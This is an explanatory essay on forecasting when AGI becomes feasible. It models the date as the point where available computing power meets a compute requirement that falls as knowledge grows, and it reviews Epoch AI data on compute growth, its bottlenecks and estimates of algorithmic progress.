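# Computing power, algorithms and the unknown requirement: modelling when AGI becomes feasible

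## What are the three factors, and how do they set a date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of a human professional. Forecasts of its arrival go back to at least the 1970s, and many of them start from computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computing power AGI needs, extends the historical trend in computer hardware, and reads off the year in which the hardware reaches the estimate. The weak point is the estimate of need, because the amount depends on how well the builders understand what they are building. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, put that dependence at the centre of a simple model. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, described the arrival date as the product of three factors: the computing power available, the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms,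 and an unknown function that gives the computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. ("Product" here means outcome. Nobody multiplies the three together.)

Any date depends on what counts as AGI. In *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected that by 2040 there would be a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being, which requires human-like sight and movement as well as thought. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Uncertain Future, a 2009 forecasting website, define human-level AI more loosely. It must solve problems, take initiative and pursue real-world goals as competently as a person, but it may lack social common sense or a sense of humour. A machine could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so two forecasters with identical graphs can name different years solely because they define AGI differently.

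A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s a rate, so a machine that runs at 10^13 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using many examples, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute (the total FLOP used to produce it). In a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove, by the same fraction. Nobody has a formula that converts a model's error into a list of jobs it can do.

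### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's model began as a reply to Moravec. In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, but his mainframe was far too slow even for that. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that this put him at odds with his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory, about "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth. Moravec thought it needed better hardware. He made a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, then redid it more carefully in the 1980s using the retina as a guide, and arrived at ten trillion (10^13) operations per second. He then plotted the falling cost of computing to estimate when machines would reach that speed.

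In an invented dialogue, Yudkowsky presents Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) as projecting strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". This is probably unfair to the book. The date seems to come from a sentence about hardware, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. It said that if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Other commenters pointed to a passage that puts human equivalence forty years off, in 2028.

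Hardware that matched Moravec's figure for the brain arrived on time. Yudkowsky's footnote gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached it, but Moravec had already reported several such machines by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one out of 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Nobody knew what software to run on it to produce a mind. Whether or not Moravec's figure is right, a computer that matched it was not enough given what people knew in 2004.

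### The picture, stated exactly

The three factors translate into three functions.

- H(t) is the computing power available at date t.
- K(t) is the knowledge level at date t: what people then know about cognition, algorithms and how to build AI.
- R(K) is the compute requirement function, the least computing power sufficient for AGI at knowledge level K.

AGI becomes feasible at the first date t at which H(t) ≥ R(K(t)). Yudkowsky describes this as the point on a graph where a rising line for the hardware available crosses a falling line for the hardware required. Moravec had carefully drawn the rising line, but he drew the requirement as a horizontal line at the estimated computing power of the human brain.

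H and R have to be in the same unit, and the choice of unit has changed since Moravec wrote. He compared the operations per second of a computer with those of a brain. Yudkowsky points out that this was natural in 1988, when most AI programs had no significant training phase. A programmer wrote a chess program, and the program played chess. Modern neural networks take far more computation to train than to run for one task, so forecasters now usually take H to be the total FLOP in the largest training run anyone can afford, and R to be the total FLOP needed to produce the first AGI. Strictly, a builder needs enough computing power both to train the AGI and to run it.

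R should fall or stay the same as knowledge grows. Suppose people at knowledge level K know a set of methods that would work, each needing a certain amount of computing power. R(K) is the smallest of these amounts. Learning something new adds methods to the set and removes none, so this minimum can fall but not rise. Yudkowsky calls knowledge "a ratchet that usually only turns one way". There are exceptions, since people can forget a technique or keep it secret. The argument gives only the direction of change, so R could stay flat for twenty years and then drop a thousandfold in a single year.

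Yudkowsky illustrates the fall with a thought experiment. Give the researchers of 1960 a computer of unlimited power. They know so little about minds that their cheapest quick route to AGI is to rerun evolution as a tournament among programs, at a cost of something like 10^43 operations. Researchers of 2021 know gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by small repeated corrections, and this takes about ten orders of magnitude off the bill. He trusts neither number and offers them as a concession to readers who insist on biological comparisons. His own reference point is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. If such a textbook is possible, the world has had enough hardware for decades, and all of the remaining wait is a wait for knowledge. (That it is possible is his conviction. He argues for it from the inefficiency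 of brains, and nobody can check it yet.)

The crossing date is the earliest at which someone with both the knowledge and the hardware could build AGI, but it may actually be built later. Different people may hold the knowledge and the hardware, funding may be lacking, and a method that works on paper can take years to engineer. In the same comments, the writer Gwern Branwen treated Moravec's hardware dates as dates for a prerequisite, because research on the right methods starts in earnest only once the machines exist and then needs time. A modeller can enter that delay as a lag after the crossing or as a spurt in K that follows the hardware, and either way AGI arrives later than the hardware date.

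Earlier work had split the question in similar ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) separately considered the brain's processing power, when hardware would match it, and how people might create the software. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that combined users' probability distributions into a distribution over dates. Users entered separate distributions for how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would last, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a disaster such as nuclear war was. The application treated the hardware and the understanding that a brain model would need as independent of each other, a simplification that its makers acknowledged and that bears directly on R.

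### The simplest case

With two further assumptions the crossing date becomes a one-line formula. Let G be today's gap between requirement and hardware in orders of magnitude, that is, log10 R − log10 H. Suppose that hardware grows by h orders of magnitude a year and that new knowledge lowers the requirement by a orders of magnitude a year. After T years the gap is G − (h + a)T, and it closes when

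T = G / (h + a).

If the gap is a millionfold (G = 6) and h and a are both 0.5, the wait is 6 years. In that time, hardware grows a thousandfold and the requirement falls a thousandfold, together closing the gap. If knowledge does not advance, a = 0 and the wait is 12 years. These are round numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates.

Moravec once worked through the case where a = 0. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to their developers. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought knowledge was the constraint, and asked why progress on those problems should follow hardware. Moravec replied with a toy model in which researchers have computers of 100 MIPS (million instructions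 per second), AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is six orders of magnitude and yearly doubling makes h about 0.3, so his answer is year 6/0.3 = 20.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec had also estimated that computers were a million times too slow, and he thought the field could close the gap in ten years. Over the next two decades, researchers' machines became about a hundred times faster, but his estimate of the computing power needed also rose about a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The actual requirement, R, cannot rise unless people forget what they know, but estimates of R can rise as fast as hardware improves.

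The formula also shows why forecasts of this kind look more reliable than they are. An error in G moves the date by that error divided by (h + a). With the round numbers above, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years, and at one doubling a year it moves the date by ten. Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec makes this defence, saying that even three orders of magnitude amount to only ten years of Moore's law. Large errors do have small effects on the date as long as exponential growth continues and the forecaster knows G to within a few orders of magnitude. But at the round-number rate, a forecaster who cannot say whether G is 2 or 20 cannot say whether AGI will become feasible in 2 years or 20.

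### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives knowledge a single rate, a, which treats a better algorithm as equivalent to some multiple of the hardware. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted this in the comments. She wrote AI capability as a function of two separate inputs, algorithms and compute, and asked whether the classic search method of chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, given any reasonable advantage in computing power. She also asked whether chatbots in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any size. If they could not, the new method is not equivalent to any particular number of extra computers. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. He still thought one could convert a later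 year's computing power into its equivalent in 2020 methods at a fairly smooth rate. Kosoy replied that the equivalent may not exist, because if the methods of 2020 stall, only an astronomical amount of computing would let them match a later method. Her logic is right, because the conversion works only over a range where both methods still improve with compute, and a forecast of AGI has to extend it to a level of performance that neither has reached.

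The formula also assumes that h and a are constant and that neither depends on the other. Hanson had seen the problem with treating them as independent in Moravec's toy model. Moravec had tried variants in which the field fires researchers and spends their salaries on machines. AI arrives in year 19 if half the researchers are fired, and in year 14 if only ten out of a thousand remain, provided that those ten can make all the necessary discoveries, which Moravec did not believe. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of successful discoveries given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He noted that without some penalty for using many workers at once, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

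Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, spelled out the link between the two rates in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and gives them a reason to look for algorithms that use it well, so part of what looks like progress in software comes from hardware. Suppose that half of a in the toy example depends on growth in hardware. If hardware then stops growing, h falls to zero, a falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the wait is 24 years instead of the 12 given by the formula with independent rates. If all of a depends on growth in hardware, the lines never meet.

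Last, the formula needs R to be finite today. G is a number only if some method that people already know would produce AGI given enough computing power, and for most of the history of AI there was no good reason to think so. Yudkowsky recalls the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 separate models. Its makers did not train one big model, as an engineer today might expect, because in 2007 nobody had a standard way to get better results by using much more computing power. Methods of that kind level off, and if they level off below AGI, R is infinite no matter how fast hardware improves.

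In 2021 he suspected the same of language models. He thought the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained with the techniques of the time, would mostly stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone much further, but their makers also changed the methods, so his guess about the unchanged design has never been cleanly tested.

If R is infinite, the requirement has no trend to extrapolate. It becomes finite only when somebody finds a method that keeps improving with scale, and it may then be above the available computing power or already far below it. McCarthy's joke about Newtons and Einsteins amounts to a forecast that it will be far below. On his view, AGI becomes feasible when that discovery is made, and Moravec's graph shows only that computers will be powerful enough by then.

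## How fast does available computing power grow, and what limits it?

Available computing power, Moravec's rising line, is the best measured of the three factors. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. For AI models since 2010, its estimate is 4.4-fold a year.

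Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude, more than twice the 0.3 in Moravec's toy model. Better chips explain only part of this growth. Developers have also bought many more chips and run them for longer, and they can't keep increasing either indefinitely at the present pace.

### The parts of the growth

The FLOP used in a training run equal the number of chips multiplied by the peak FLOP/s of each chip, the fraction of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation), and the run's length in seconds. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s, perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at a third of peak speed. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives roughly that figure for the largest models of 2024, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

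Since these quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI took 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at the time, and fitted a trend to each quantity wherever data existed.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the hardware | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips in the run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
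| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The first three growth rates multiply to 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65, somewhat short of 4.17. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because developers disclose different facts about different models. For the models where all three parts are known, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation may contribute a further factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have an estimate. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth in the three parts, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

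The same growth can be split into growth in spending and growth in the computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold, which together give 2.4 × 1.35 = 3.2-fold growth a year. Run length is not a factor here because the cost of a run already covers all the time it occupies the chips. It is a separate factor only when "spending" means the purchase price of the chips. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on an earlier forecast, multiplies factors for chip purchases, price and run length, and reports 3.6-fold growth a year. The estimates come from different sets of models and years, so they need not agree exactly. They put h, the yearly growth in orders of magnitude, between about 0.5 and 0.7.

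A developer can also enlarge a run by giving it a bigger share of the company's chips. Nobody has measured how fast this share grows each year. Researchers at Epoch AI think that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Final runs make up a much smaller share of all spending on research and development (R&D) compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

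The share of a company's R&D computing power that goes to final training runs cannot exceed 100%. A company that now gives them a tenth can raise that share at most tenfold, which alone could sustain fivefold annual growth in the computing power used for final runs for less than eighteen months.

### The levels reached

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate for any training run. There are no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The fivefold trend is therefore based on older runs, and its continuation through 2026 is an extrapolation.

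Outsiders can see buildings, power connections and accounts more easily than training runs. The usual unit for comparing data centres is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. In August 2024 the largest data centre had about 80,000, and Epoch AI found that the record has since doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. By September 2026 the record holder, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000. It had 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and had cost $35 billion. In an earlier Epoch AI series, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every thirteen, or 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. This implies that performance per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, close to the separate estimate of 1.35.

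Companies' total capacity has grown faster still. OpenAI had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this capacity grew from 103,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 17-fold in two years. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error.

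The capital comes mostly from the largest cloud companies. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts their planned spending 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) gives a similar total for 2026, nearly $700 billion, and notes that part of it pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep. Multiplying the 1.77-fold rise in spending by a 1.35-fold rise in computing power per dollar gives 2.4-fold growth. This is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

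### Why "available" is ambiguous

H is the largest training run anyone can afford, but its size depends on whether we count the chips at one site, in one company's fleet or all suitable chips in the world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world total was over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Running each of these three groups of chips for 100 days at a third of peak speed gives very different amounts of computation.

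| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known data centre, September 2026 | 700,000 | 2 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| All AI chips, January 2026 | over 15 million | over 4 × 10^28 |

OpenAI's fleet could in principle have performed ten times the FLOP used to train Grok 4, and all the world's chips together could have performed almost a hundred times as much. These figures ignore the difficulty of spreading one training run over many sites. If h and a are each half an order of magnitude per year, as in the earlier example, a factor of ten in computing power shifts the crossing date by one year.

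No developer devotes all its computing power to one training run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving its users, and most of the R&D part went to experiments. Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing power a developer can use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, while Google rents out much of its own to other firms. Customer demand also keeps shifting chips to inference. Epoch's newsletter estimated in May 2026 that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

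The largest training run can be much smaller than available computing power would allow, and GPT-5 illustrates this gap. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this trend. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

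Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a likely reason. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then train it further on particular tasks (post-training). From late 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason through problems, which gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matched what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitive pressure left it without enough time for the extra experiments and data collection. OpenAI's total R&D spending on compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

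So H rose while OpenAI's flagship run shrank. More widely, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the record for the largest run was growing fivefold a year. Epoch expected developers to return to larger runs once post-training made up a substantial part of the cost, but no public estimate is yet available to test that prediction.

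### What could slow it down

Progress limits the **time** a training run can usefully last, because its chips and methods become outdated along the way. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, with the chips and algorithms available then, so its value in up-to-date computing power is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses 3-fold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in computing power per dollar. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, about 1.4, and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months.

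On Epoch's trend, runs reach the ceiling around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data, argued in a 2025 podcast that runs had probably stopped lengthening already, because developers do not want to wait six months before they can start turning a model into a product. She thought three to six months was a reasonable length. Without longer runs, she expected growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year, and the table of parts gives about the same figure (4.17 / 1.53 = 2.7). Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then reach the remaining limits sooner.

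Those limits mainly cause delay. Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to a developer's wait for computing power. By their estimate, renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the developer needs a very large site and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years each.

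Their argument also depends on how investors behave. Investors pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next, rather than committing a thousand times today's budget at once. Longer lead times therefore slow the whole sequence. OpenAI's stock of computing power was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until 2035.

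**Electric power** is one source of these delays. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. If OpenAI's power use kept tripling, it would reach about 51 GW by the end of 2028, whereas all the world's AI computing drew "tens of gigawatts" in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips relieve some of the pressure. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold while its electrical capacity grew between nine- and tenfold. xAI also finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Edelman and Ho accept such cases as evidence that lead times can shrink, but doubt that they can shrink enough.

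Projections suggest that the supply of **chips** leaves considerable room for growth in computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that by 2030 manufacturers could supply enough chips for a single training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, after allowing for those used by competing developers and for inference. Its range was 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which also starts from supply-chain limits, expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. Recent figures show little sign of a ceiling. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped chips for Google equal to about two million H100s, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. World sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, when they grew sixfold. Epoch AI sees some further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect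 a gap between chip generations.

**Memory** can limit computing power because a chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in the total memory bandwidth of AI chips at 4.1-fold a year, so memory had kept up with computing power until then. That figure does not show when memory supply would become the limit.

**Money** has so far limited the growth of computing power less than the lead-time argument predicted. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its growth at fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest laboratories plan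 projects that would cost far more than their current profits.

The companies that build the data centres are nearer their financial limits. Epoch found in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, draw on reserves or raise money elsewhere. The laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so increasing their share could multiply their combined computing power by at most three to five.

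### When spending can only keep pace with the economy

Spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If the four cloud companies kept raising their spending by 77% a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise roughly that much for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

Once spending on chips is a fixed share of the economy and runs stop getting longer, H grows only through economic growth and improvements in computing power per dollar. Computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and a typical modern economy grows about 2%, so H grows by 1.35 × 1.02, or 1.38-fold, a year, which makes h about 0.14. A tenfold increase then takes seven years, compared with under a year and a half at fivefold annual growth. Even if the economy grew 10% a year, H would grow only about 1.5-fold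 a year.

In the earlier example of a millionfold gap with a = 0.5, the wait is 5 years if h = 0.7 and 9.4 years if h = 0.14. The wait would be longer if slower hardware growth also slowed progress in algorithms, which Shulman expected it to do.

Forecasters expect growth to slow gradually. *Slowdown After 2028* places the slowdown after that year. In the 2025 podcast, Edelman and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, thought that the largest training run would reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That would be 200 times Grok 4's compute in about five and a half years, or growth of 2.6-fold a year, so their projection assumes that the trend of fivefold growth a year ends.

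### From slower computing power to slower progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower growth in computing power would affect AI capability. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizon at 50% success on software tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

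In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

Y = F(AC), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

The exponent β says how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ how much additional experiments help. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, A^(−β) E^λ has to stay constant, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D computing power, which grows at rate g, then

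growth rate of Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g,

where ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with algorithms held fixed. If ε is constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. The effect runs through both terms, since developers have less to train with and also fewer experiments to learn from.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for unevenly balanced training. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon nearly three times as long. The trend flattened somewhat among the largest models, and the test covered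 only two families. The researchers call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then entered OpenAI's projection of its spending from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrived in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrived seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Allowing for the flattening increased the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference: halving the growth in computing power reduced the growth in time horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

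The forecasting model's constant ε was derived from a steady seven-month doubling in time horizons, which did not last. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A proportional rule could explain this only if the growth rate of computing power had more than doubled, but OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than before. The change coincided with AI models that use far more computing power for inference, which the forecasting model leaves out. Its exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The direction of its forecast is more secure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also predicted that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

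The more contested assumption is that experiments limit algorithmic progress and that extra labour, human or artificial, cannot replace them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance this is wrong, and that AI systems doing AI research could speed up algorithmic progress without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would fail once this happened. Hardware growth could then slow to 1.4-fold a year while the computing power required for AGI fell faster than ever.

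## How is algorithmic progress measured, and how fast is it?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by taking a level of performance that AI systems have already reached and estimating how much less computing power it takes to reach it a year later. This stands in for the rate at which new knowledge lowers the computing power that AGI needs, which nobody can measure because nobody has built AGI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, puts the range of published estimates at threefold to 60-fold a year, and some older estimates are below twofold.

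The disagreement moves the crossing date by years. In the example of a millionfold gap, with hardware growing at h = 0.7, the wait is 6.5 years if algorithmic progress is 1.7-fold a year (a = 0.23), 5.1 years if it is threefold (a = 0.48), and 2.4 years if it is 60-fold (a = 1.78).

### From two training curves to one number

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method's computing power would have to grow to match a new method. Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with an old method and finds that the reducible error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in C then cuts the error by 11%. The developer repeats the exercise with a new method, and at 10^21 FLOP its error is 5% lower. To match it, the old method needs g times as much compute, where

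g^(−0.05) = 0.95, so g = 0.95^(−20) ≈ 2.8.

The old method would need 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 2.8. If the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the same 5% improvement would be a gain of only 1.7 times.

The gain therefore depends as much on the usefulness of extra computing power as on the quality of the new method. Where extra compute helps little, it takes an enormous amount to match even a modest improvement in method. This causes much of the trouble with the published figures.

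Researchers have measured real pairs of curves, mostly for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports a 6.3-fold gain from the transformer at 10^15 FLOP. The gain was larger at higher compute, which most estimates of progress ignore.

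Nobody retrains the methods of 2015 at the scale of 2026, so most researchers measure algorithmic progress using published models. Ho, for example, compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) with GPT-3 (2020). The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Ho used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute would have produced the same improvement, which works out at two- to fivefold progress a year.

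*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this procedure to the way economists estimate productivity growth. They subtract the combined growth in labour and capital from the growth in output and call the rest productivity growth. Algorithmic progress is likewise measured as the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain, so the estimate also includes gains from anything else that raises scores, such as better data and practice on the test.

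### Early measurements on fixed tasks

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt to collect figures on algorithmic progress. It covered fields such as chess and the factoring of large numbers, but little machine learning. Its measures of performance do not convert easily into computing power. Ajeya Cotra relied on Paul Christiano's reading of them in her forecasting report, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length. In his reading, the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months, depending on the field, which means it fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year.

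Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown ran a cleaner test in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt six open-source image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On the fitted trend, the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year.

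This design is strong because the researchers counted every FLOP and kept the target fixed. But they had only six models and one target, which was easy by 2019. Cotra thought that narrow benchmarks like this would probably overstate progress on broader tasks, because many researchers were competing directly on them, so she used the result to estimate a slower rate. The benchmark turned out to understate progress on broader tasks.

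Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how much the choice of target matters. On ImageNet, the same image-recognition test, they found these halving times for the training compute needed at each level of accuracy:

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

A halving time of 0.67 months means the compute requirement falls about 250,000-fold a year, which is not a believable rate of invention. Choosing a performance target close to the best that older methods can reach at any size can produce such a number. Extra compute barely improves the older methods near that limit, so they would need an enormous amount of it to match a newer method. Kosoy's doubt about converting methods into computing power applies at these levels of performance.

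The retrospective on Cotra's forecast attributes the slow rate of progress measured at AlexNet's accuracy to the easy target. That can be only part of the explanation, because near that accuracy, about 63%, Erdil and Besiroglu still found progress roughly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had. The choice of models also affects the measured rate.

### Fitting a formula to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did without retraining. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with their sizes, amounts of training data and errors at predicting text, and fitted a scaling law to all of them at once. The law had one unusual feature, which was that parameters and data became more valuable with each passing year. Leaving out the part for model size, it is

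error = E + B / (D^s · e^(qt)),

where D is the amount of training data, t the year, and E and B are constants. The exponent s says how much extra data helps, and q says how fast methods improve. To keep the error the same from one year to the next, s ln D + qt has to stay constant, so the data needed falls at a rate of q/s a year.

Combining the effects on model size and data, they found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 2.7-fold progress a year, which later writers usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, gives two- to sixfold a year, which matches that interval. Ho's newsletter essay gives a wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, recalculated with updated data.

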